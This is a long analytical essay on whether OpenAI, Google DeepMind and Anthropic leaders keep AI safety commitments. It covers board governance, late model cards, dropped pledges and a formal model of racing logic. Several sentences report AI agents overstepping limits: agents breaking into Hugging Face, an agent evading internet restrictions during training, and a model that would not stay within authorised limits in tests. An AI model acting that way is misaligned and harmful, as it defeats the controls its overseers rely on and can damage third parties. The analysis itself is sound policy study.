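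The most obvious cause was competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and Altman responded by writing on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He set the faster pace, although many chief executives would probably have done the same. Nobody has shown that he decided to launch this product before its system card was ready.

Anyone could see that the system card was missing, so poor candour doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI was similarly open that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get one. Critics could dispute that reasoning because the company had stated it publicly.

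Altman's truthfulness is therefore the central issue in the first lapse and an open question in the exit agreements. OpenAI's shortage of chips and its haste explain the other two lapses more simply. Only those two involved public safety commitments, so the evidence that Altman's candour affected whether OpenAI kept its commitments is weaker than the amount of testimony about him might suggest.

### Why the board could not make its decision last

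The directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call on Friday, 17 November. They made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit in response, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

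Sutskever had changed sides by then. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", but he did not say his report had been wrong.

The directors had legal power, but OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff or its main investor. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible because they could leave together and keep working on the same technology. Many also had money at stake, since they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing "an evil coup", though her account of the calls is second-hand.

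The board also made mistakes. WilmerHale found that it acted hastily and did not warn key stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The board accused him of poor candour but gave no examples, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him. Publishing two or three well-documented incidents might have changed some minds.

But the directors had a reason to act quickly and in secret. They suspected Altman of misleading them, and if they had warned him, he could have rallied his supporters before they voted. Investigating him was also difficult, because most of the people who knew the facts worked for him. McCauley pointed out that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Microsoft was better placed to find out what was happening at OpenAI, since their agreements allowed it to embed 20 full-time employees there.

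Altman said at the trial that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI. His return in 2023 suggests that a leader without a controlling stake can still become very hard to remove if staff and investors would rather lose the board than the leader. A board can enforce candour by dismissing a leader only if the company can survive the dismissal.

The directors who replaced Altman's critics took less drastic steps. In March 2024 they strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Directors can learn about a skipped review through a hotline without relying on the chief executive, and they can act on it without dismissing anyone. But they also put Altman back on the board, and Campbell worried that the first new members lacked their predecessors' experience of AI safety.

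A hotline works only if employees feel safe using it. The disputed dismissals of three safety employees in October 2026 may have made others more cautious about reporting problems, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is right.

### High scores and costly pauses

OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments, which covers the period when Altman's directors say he was keeping them uninformed. If poor candour at the top reliably led to broken promises, OpenAI should have one of the worst records of the five companies.

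Perhaps candour to directors and disclosure to the public are different habits. Researchers and policy staff write most of a company's safety documents, and they can do it well even if the chief executive misleads the board. But a study based on companies' own disclosures is also poorly suited to detecting a company that isn't candid. The AI Safety Index relies less on companies' own accounts, so OpenAI's second place there is harder to dismiss.

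OpenAI's decisions in 2026 also count in its favour. In August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

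These decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race, and its safety framework lets it relax some safeguards if competitors do. They also suggest that bad news was reaching people with the power to act on it, which is the purpose of candour. They are probably better evidence about OpenAI in 2026 than testimony about how Altman treated his colleagues in 2023.

The August pause is weaker evidence than the shelved release, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI could hardly have continued as normal. The tests that the shelved model failed were internal, so OpenAI could have launched it without telling anyone about them.

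## Concern without final authority: Hassabis inside Alphabet

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman but struggled to learn what he was doing. Since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis has worked under people who could overrule him. He has warned about AI for years, yet the laboratory he ran has a middling record on safety. That record may be weak evidence about his beliefs, because other people at Google may have made the decisions behind it.

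### What a leader can do without the last word

A leader without final authority over a decision can only try to persuade whoever has it, perhaps by threatening to resign or complain in public. Suppose a head of research wants to hold back a model for a month until its safety report is ready, but the chief executive wants to launch it now. Unless the head of research has a veto, the model probably launches without the report, and outsiders see the same result as if the head of research had never cared about it.

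If Chin and colleagues are right that a leader's values matter more when the leader has more power, Hassabis's concern should be less useful for predicting what Google does than Amodei's is for predicting what Anthropic does. Google DeepMind's third place among the five companies fits this idea, but also many others. Individual decisions are better evidence, especially those in which Hassabis visibly took part.

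### Who decides at Alphabet

Hassabis directed Google DeepMind's research until August 2026. Google had formed the laboratory in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and had put him in charge. He reported to Pichai, who answers to a board that Page and Brin can replace if they vote together.

Hassabis had less say over products, and his influence there seems to have shrunk. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, a second job as Google's chief AI architect, to get models into products faster. He reported directly to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one, according to Reuters. By August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis, according to a source in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

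*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites one DeepMind engineer who said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google denied that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

| Decision | Who appears to make it | Hassabis's part |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory researches | Its head: Hassabis until August 2026, then Kavukcuoglu | Led it |
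| When a Gemini model comes out | Laboratory and product executives, with Pichai above them | Unclear |
| Google's published AI principles | Google's senior management | Publicly defended the 2025 change |
| Military contracts | Google, under Pichai | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It urged the laboratory to appoint an executive risk officer and have independent auditors check its work, and gave it a C- for governance, below Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C. But this criticism is about the lack of a check on executives. Hassabis was an executive and may have been able to stop a release himself.

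His new title probably gives him less power. A company's board chair can help dismiss its chief executive, but Google DeepMind is a division, and Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. In the memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he wanted to "help influence what is to come". Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly would not change, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

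### DeepMind's attempts to bind its owner

Hassabis seems to have worried early about who would control DeepMind's work. When Google bought the company, the founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but neither company would say who sat on it.

One attempt at outside oversight went badly. In 2015 DeepMind invited Musk, who had tried to buy the company the year before, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. They heard DeepMind's plans and used them to "double-cross" Hassabis, according to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quoted in *Book review*. Musk co-founded OpenAI that year. The passage is sympathetic to Hassabis, and Musk would presumably tell the story differently. Still, it shows a practical difficulty with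 such boards, since the people who know enough to supervise an AI laboratory may also want to compete with it.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for legal independence, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They wanted a structure like that of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks.

Negotiating for years takes more effort than signing a statement, so the attempt is some evidence that Hassabis meant what he said. But many managers would like more independence from head office, whatever they think about AI. The episode is better evidence that Google could refuse him on a question he cared about. He also stayed after the refusal, which may have made any later threat to leave less convincing.

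The conditions of the sale were private, so they don't count as safety commitments, and outsiders can't easily check whether Google kept them.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

In spring 2025 Google released a model it called its most capable, without the safety documentation it had promised governments. The dates below come mainly from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a case against the company by the campaign group PauseAI.

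| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product says a model card will come when the model leaves the experimental stage |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with detailed test results |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its promises |

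The first model card had only a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had already said that the tests were complete, which makes the second explanation more likely.

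The longer document reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. If so, the delay probably did little direct harm, but for a month outsiders had no way to know that.

#### What Google had promised

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three relevant promises. Two were the public-reporting promises in the White House and Seoul commitments. The White House commitments cover only models that advance the frontier. The third was a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Google accepted this code in 2023, and it asks developers to report their systems' capabilities and limitations.

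Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count. Instead, it defended itself by calling the release "experimental". Doshi said such releases let Google collect feedback from a limited group before the full launch. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

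If calling a model experimental suspends the duty to report on it, a company can decide when its commitment to report takes effect. It could keep the label on its newest model and publish the report only when a successor was ready. The parliamentarians' letter, published as PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

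#### Late or broken?

None of the promises set a deadline, so it is probably fairest to call the model card "late", as with OpenAI's deep research and xAI's Grok 4. Google has a weaker defence on outside testing. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. When Fortune asked in April whether British or American government evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. The 28 April document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

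In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research. The institute had received it only after the release. This late access probably broke no promise, because under the Seoul commitments, companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google also took four months to explain the arrangement, which is closer to a breach. The commitments allow companies to withhold some commercially sensitive details, but these names can't have been very sensitive, since Google later gave them to TIME.

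The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model. They could not enforce these requests. When a member of parliament asked in July about Google's compliance, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

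The letter was addressed to Hassabis, but spokespeople answered for Google, and a product executive had given the public explanation in April. Nobody has shown that he approved the launch without a model card. But his laboratory built the model and could have documented it sooner. He might have needed Pichai's agreement to delay the launch, but probably not to have his own staff start writing the model card earlier.

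#### Documentation since then

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card on launch day. That suggests the company had no general policy of publishing weeks late, although it may have been late with other versions.

Models released in 2026 are a poorer test of whether Google keeps voluntary promises. Since January, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so publishing on time may only show that Google obeys the law. Gemini 4 would also be weak evidence about Hassabis, because Google was still training it when he stepped down. If its documentation was late, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would be the people to ask why.

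### The weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after a backlash over a defence contract called Project Maven. Removing it was a rollback, though the promise is a borderline safety commitment because it concerned what Google would build.

In April 2026, 14 months after the removal, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. If the old pledge had still been in force, the deal might have broken it, depending on how the Pentagon used the model.

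Hassabis took a public part in the rollback. He and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the company's blog post about the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Eleven years earlier, DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes.

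Hassabis may have changed his mind as international competition over AI grew, or he may have opposed the change in private and then defended it out of loyalty, as senior managers often do. His signature doesn't show which. But if Google had overruled him, he could have let someone else defend the decision. By signing, he gave it the support of one of the company's most trusted voices on AI risk, so he shares responsibility for it even if he did not make it.

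Commercial and political incentives mattered too. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all made similar agreements for classified use. A company could refuse, but when Anthropic did, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

Google's staff seem to have seen the Pentagon deal as Pichai's decision. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking him, not Hassabis, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to change the policy from inside. A group in London began a campaign for union recognition. The research linking employees' values to corporate conduct suggests that such pressure can work, but Google kept the contract.

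### The July 2026 proposal

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he gave up his post, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would work under federal oversight, like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would probably provide most of its funding.

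The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The standards body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

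At the mandatory stage, people outside Google could stop a Gemini release even if its executives wanted to go ahead. That would provide the independent check that the Future of Life Institute could not find inside the laboratory. Hassabis wrote that developers were caught in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. Because rivals would have to pass the same tests, the requirement could slow Google without putting it at a disadvantage.

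The early, voluntary stage is much weaker. A developer could submit a model one day before release and still comply with "up to 30 days". Publishing a model card would be only a recommended practice, though Google had already promised in 2023 to report on its major models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a firmer approach, with a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. An industry-funded body might also be reluctant to fail its funders' models. Hassabis partly anticipated this problem by suggesting that the body eventually write tests developers couldn't see in advance.

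The proposal had some effect in Washington, or at least was well timed. Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the administration had gone well and that he wanted the body to be working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after he published the essay that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model. A leader who can't commit his employer may achieve more by persuading a government to bind the whole industry.

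But Hassabis did not promise that Google DeepMind would follow the proposed rules in the meantime. He was still its chief executive and could have tried to give outside testers 30 days with the next Gemini model. Later that summer, when he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, he again made no specific promise on Google's behalf.

### No authority, unused authority or slow process

Hassabis's lack of final authority explains the failed bid for independence well and the Pentagon deal fairly well. It explains the late model card poorly, because his own laboratory could have written it sooner. It also can't fully explain Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge, which he chose to defend in public.

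Perhaps he had enough authority to prevent some of these lapses and didn't use it. He may have thought a three-week delay too minor to fight over, or saved his influence for larger disputes. He may also have been focused on other things. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally", according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

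The model card could also have been late unintentionally, because approvals were slow. In a company of Google's size, researchers, lawyers and product managers may all have to approve a public document. Google described the report as "forthcoming" within about a week of the launch and did publish it, which fits this explanation. But Google gave the model to all its free users within days, so somebody had decided, perhaps without noticing, that the launch mattered more than the safety report. Slow approvals also don't explain why Google left reporters' questions about government testing unanswered, or why it deliberately rewrote its weapons pledge.

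A slow process and unused authority probably best explain the Gemini lapse. Hassabis's limited power better explains Google's military policy, although he made that policy easier to defend. His public warnings would have been a poor guide to either outcome. A forecaster would have done better to know who had to approve a launch and whether that person would wait for the safety report.

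## The argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier

A leader with the authority to keep a safety commitment may break it because they fear AI. Suppose a company has promised two months of safety tests before each release, and a reckless rival is one month behind. If the company keeps its promise, the rival takes the lead. The chief executive might sincerely conclude that the world would be safer if the company skipped the tests.

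That conclusion rests on indispensability reasoning, the argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. If we don't lead, a company that cares less about safety will.
3. Our AI would be less dangerous than theirs.
4. Therefore, a promise that costs us the lead raises the total risk.

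The third step doesn't follow from the second, because a company can care about safety and be bad at it. Someone can also accept the first three steps as a reason to start an AI company without using the fourth to excuse a breach.

### From OpenAI's founding to Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Altman made the argument to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit.

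Six months later, Altman proposed a safeguard to Musk in an email that OpenAI has since published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This rule could have made OpenAI lose to Google, even though the founders were also discussing why they should beat it.

Musk also feared Google's DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his view that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". His later case for xAI was similar. He thought that a pause was unrealistic and that his own truth-seeking approach was the best he could offer, which correspond to the first and third steps of the argument.

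Anthropic originally stressed a different reason for working with the most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This reason doesn't depend on rivals being careless. It would also let Anthropic stay slightly behind the leader, since the essay warned about safety researchers being stuck "far behind the frontier".

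Anthropic makes the argument about rivals explicitly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about its AI model. The document calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of ceding it to others. Neither document says that Anthropic may break a promise to stay at the frontier. The 2023 essay announced that the company planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met.

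### When the argument justifies a breach

Let q be the company's chance of leading if it keeps its promise, and Q its chance if it breaks it. Let s be the risk of catastrophe if the company leads, r the risk if a rival leads, and d the risk that the breach adds to the company's own AI. The total risk is qs + (1 − q)r if the company keeps its promise and Q(s + d) + (1 − Q)r if it breaks it. Breaking the promise lowers the total only if

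(Q − q)(r − s) > Qd

The left side, the benefit, is the extra chance of leading multiplied by how much safer the company is than its rival. The right side, the harm, is the added danger multiplied by the chance that the company leads and the danger matters.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a promise raises a company's chance of leading from 20 to 30 percent, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the company leads and 20 percent if its rival does. The total risk is 18 percent if the company keeps the promise, and would be 17 percent if it broke the promise without adding any danger. Breaking the promise therefore lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about 3.3 percentage points to the 10 percent risk from the company's own AI.

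If the rival's risk is really 12 percent, the true gap is two points instead of ten, and the limit falls to about 0.7 points. A chief executive who believed the first estimate could do the calculation correctly and still approve a breach almost five times as dangerous as the argument allows.

Dividing both sides by Q gives d < (1 − q/Q)(r − s). In the example, the limit on d is a third of the gap between the two companies. If the breach instead raised the company's chance of leading from 80 to 90 percent, the limit would be a ninth of the gap, or about 1.1 points. The argument therefore gives a company that will probably lead anyway little excuse for breaking its promises.

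### Two companies that reason alike

The calculation so far assumes that the rival doesn't respond. Suppose instead that two companies are equally likely to lead, and that either could raise its chance to 60 percent by breaking a promise if the other kept its own. Breaking a promise adds one percentage point to the risk that the company's AI causes a catastrophe. Each chief executive puts that risk at 10 percent for their own company and 20 percent for the other, and wants only to prevent a catastrophe.

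| What happens | Total risk, as either chief executive sees it |
|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 15.0% |
| Only their own company breaks its promise | 14.6% |
| Only the rival breaks its promise | 16.6% |
| Both break their promises | 16.0% |

Breaking the promise seems to reduce the risk whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore break it, neither gets ahead, and the risk rises from 15 to 16 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) applied the term to AI labs.

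This prisoner's dilemma needs only a disagreement about which company is safer, whereas most depend on selfishness. At least one of the two chief executives must be wrong, since the companies can't each be safer than the other. If the executives agreed that their companies were equally safe, r − s would be zero and no breach that added danger could pass the test.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus that team's safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. If e is 0, they don't mind a rival succeeding, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

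If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If μ stays at 1 but enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

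These teams cut corners because they don't want a rival to succeed, not because they think its AI is more likely to fail. Still, a founder who fears that a competitor will use AI to rule the world has very high enmity in this sense. The model also suggests that founding a new company to keep AI out of the wrong hands, as Altman and Musk both did, can increase the danger. An extra team always increases it when teams know nothing about capabilities or know everything about them. An extra team can reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.

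Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would slow the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that would hurt everyone equally cancels out of each player's decision, so both race however bad it would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which perpetual racing is possible only when the risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to hold back, whereas Armstrong and colleagues generally found secrecy safer. Because the results depend so much on the assumptions, a chief executive can't use them to predict what a real rival will do.

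### Would someone else build it, and would they be worse?

The leaders who call advanced AI inevitable have some influence over whether it gets built. If they all tell governments that nobody can stop it, governments may not try. Views of what is possible can also change quickly. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". Three months later he was calling for slower development, and three of the other four leaders backed him.

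Defenders can reply that one company's restraint won't stop the others. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. This is a good reply to anyone who wants one company to stop AI by itself. But even if advanced AI is inevitable, it could arrive later, and the delay could give researchers time to make it safer. The inequality leaves out this possible benefit because it covers only who leads.

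Some developers are careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach artificial general intelligence first. But r is the risk from whoever would lead, and most of those 72 programmes probably had no chance of leading.

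If Anthropic fell back, for example, the lead might pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which had the next-best grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. If OpenAI fell back, the lead might pass to Anthropic, which had a better grade. The grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe, but if they rank the companies even roughly correctly by that risk, r − s is negative for OpenAI, and the argument can't justify any breach by OpenAI that adds danger.

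Each company's belief in its own safety is the hardest to trust. Executives know their own precautions in detail but mostly hear about their rivals' failures. They also have income and reputation at stake. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its work might bias its view of how fast AI would progress. That work could easily also bias its view of who should build AI.

A biased company may still be right, since one developer may really be safer than the rest. But the worked example shows how much a modest error matters. A company that wanted to use this argument honestly could ask outside evaluators to estimate the gap, and go ahead only if the breach still passed the test using their estimate.

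### What a breach does to everyone else

Even if the company is safer than its rivals, breaking a promise may make them more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. It found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. A laboratory game is much simpler than a company, but the finding suggests that overtaking a rival could make that rival more reckless.

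If the breach adds k to the rival's risk, the condition becomes (Q − q)(r − s) > Qd + (1 − Q)k. In the original example, the rival still leads 70 percent of the time after the breach. A 1.4-point increase in its risk would cancel the benefit, even if the breach made the company's own AI no more dangerous.

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude because of this worry. It trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. A defender of breaches could argue that k is now close to zero because rivals are already racing as fast as they can. That is more plausible in 2026 than in 2022, but companies were still copying one another's promises in September, so they may copy one another's breaches too.

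In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." His main example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If the scientist refuses, someone equally qualified will accept, so refusing seems to achieve nothing. Glover replied that the scientist should also consider the side effects. Refusing on principle may make colleagues think less of such work, and a scientist who takes the job and then campaigns against it will look like a hypocrite.

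Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Safety commitments may work the same way, because a company has less reason to keep a burdensome promise if it expects its rivals to break theirs. A breach could then lead to others, even if it did little harm itself.

Glover argued that a small contribution to a large harm also counts. He imagined 100 bandits who each used to steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, each bandit now takes one bean from every villager's plate instead. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. Similarly, a company can't ignore the danger it adds just because no single breach makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

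A company that breaks promises also becomes less able to reassure others. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier, then released models that did so without acknowledging a change of policy. If rivals believed this, they would have less reason to trust Anthropic in a coordinated slowdown, where every company must believe that the others will stop. An openly explained rollback probably does less damage than a secret breach, but rivals would still learn that the company will give up a promise if it has enough to gain.

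### When the reasoning is correct

None of these objections shows that the argument always fails. Suppose a rival's AI would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and the company's own only 10 percent, and that breaking a promise would double the company's chance of leading from 20 to 40 percent. Breaking the promise would then reduce the overall risk if it added less than 20 percentage points to the risk from the company's own AI. If the promise required a slow test that researchers had since found to be useless, keeping the promise would be a mistake on safety grounds.

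A wider lead can also let a careful company take more precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows how capable the others are, the front-runner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of full safety. The lead helps only if the company uses it for safety. If the company instead breaks another promise to extend its lead each time a rival gets close, it never takes the extra precautions.

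Some people would refuse to add to the danger even when taking part would be expected to lead to a better outcome. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave person may see lies rule the world but must not take part in them. Glover admired people who live this way, but objected that they may be avoiding personal wrongdoing while others suffer the consequences. The opposite policy, taking part whenever the expected outcome is better, is also dangerous if everyone adopts it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, points out that people could rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference.

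In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses politicians who defend arms sales to oppressive regimes by claiming that the victims would have been no better off without the sale. He thinks this claim will often fail to justify the sales. An AI company that argues it is needed at the frontier makes a bolder claim, that people are better off because of what it does, so it should have to produce stronger evidence.

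Companies can prepare for the genuine cases by writing exceptions into their commitments in advance, as OpenAI has done for some safeguards in case competitors relax theirs. Outsiders can then judge the exception before anyone needs it. But a commitment with such an exception is likely to lapse when competition is closest, which is when the safeguards matter most.

### Why worried leaders might break more promises

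A leader's greater concern that AI could kill everyone doesn't by itself turn an unjustified breach into a justified one, even if keeping the promise would help a careless rival. If the leader's estimates of s, r and d all become ten times larger, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so whether the breach is justified doesn't change.

Concern does change how the safety benefit of breaking a promise compares with other considerations. In the first example, a breach that adds two points of danger lowers the total risk by 0.4 points. A leader who believes those figures may think this easily outweighs the embarrassment of a broken promise. For a leader who thinks all the risks are a hundredth as large, the benefit is only 0.004 points, while the embarrassment is the same. The more worried leader may therefore break the promise on safety grounds in a case where the other has little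 safety reason to do so. When breaking the promise would instead raise the total risk, the more worried leader has more reason to keep it.

Indispensability reasoning therefore predicts more breaches from leaders who worry a lot about AI risk, think poorly of their rivals and think highly of themselves. A signature on a statement about extinction doesn't show what a leader thinks of their rivals or themselves. Moral licensing, in which past good conduct makes a later lapse feel excusable, differs because it might lead a leader to break promises even without a rival.

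A company's public explanation is weak evidence that this reasoning caused a breach, because a company that broke its promise for money would also have reason to give that explanation. Emails or minutes from before the decision would be much better evidence, especially if they showed the company weighing the danger of keeping the promise against the danger of a particular rival leading. Lawsuits occasionally make such documents public, as Musk's dispute with OpenAI did.

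Which promises a leader keeps would also be evidence of whether they reason this way. A leader who does should keep promises that cost only money and drop those that would lose the company its lead. That leader should be much less willing to drop them when the nearest rival is equally careful, whereas a leader who mainly wants revenue would worry about any rival that could take customers. Once well ahead, the company should restore the promises it dropped. It should also support laws that would bind all developers, since these would remove its reason for breaking promises. Anthropic is the most obvious company to check for these signs, because it withdrew its pause pledge under one of the most worried leaders.

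## A concerned leader withdraws a pause pledge: Amodei and Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, although Amodei was still warning of catastrophe. If indispensability reasoning leads worried leaders to drop safety commitments, this should be one of the clearest examples. Anthropic and its staff have written a good deal about their reasons, so these are easier to test than those of most companies.

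### The original clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A model that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe needed level 3 protections, including security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal its weights. Anthropic (2023) committed that, if it became able to build such models before the protections were ready, it would "pause the scaling", delay new releases, or both. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting British government proposals, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

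Anthropic backed the clause by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk. It foresaw loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic kept a pause clause until 2026, but it had already widened the exception for rivals by version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

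| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Anthropic might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
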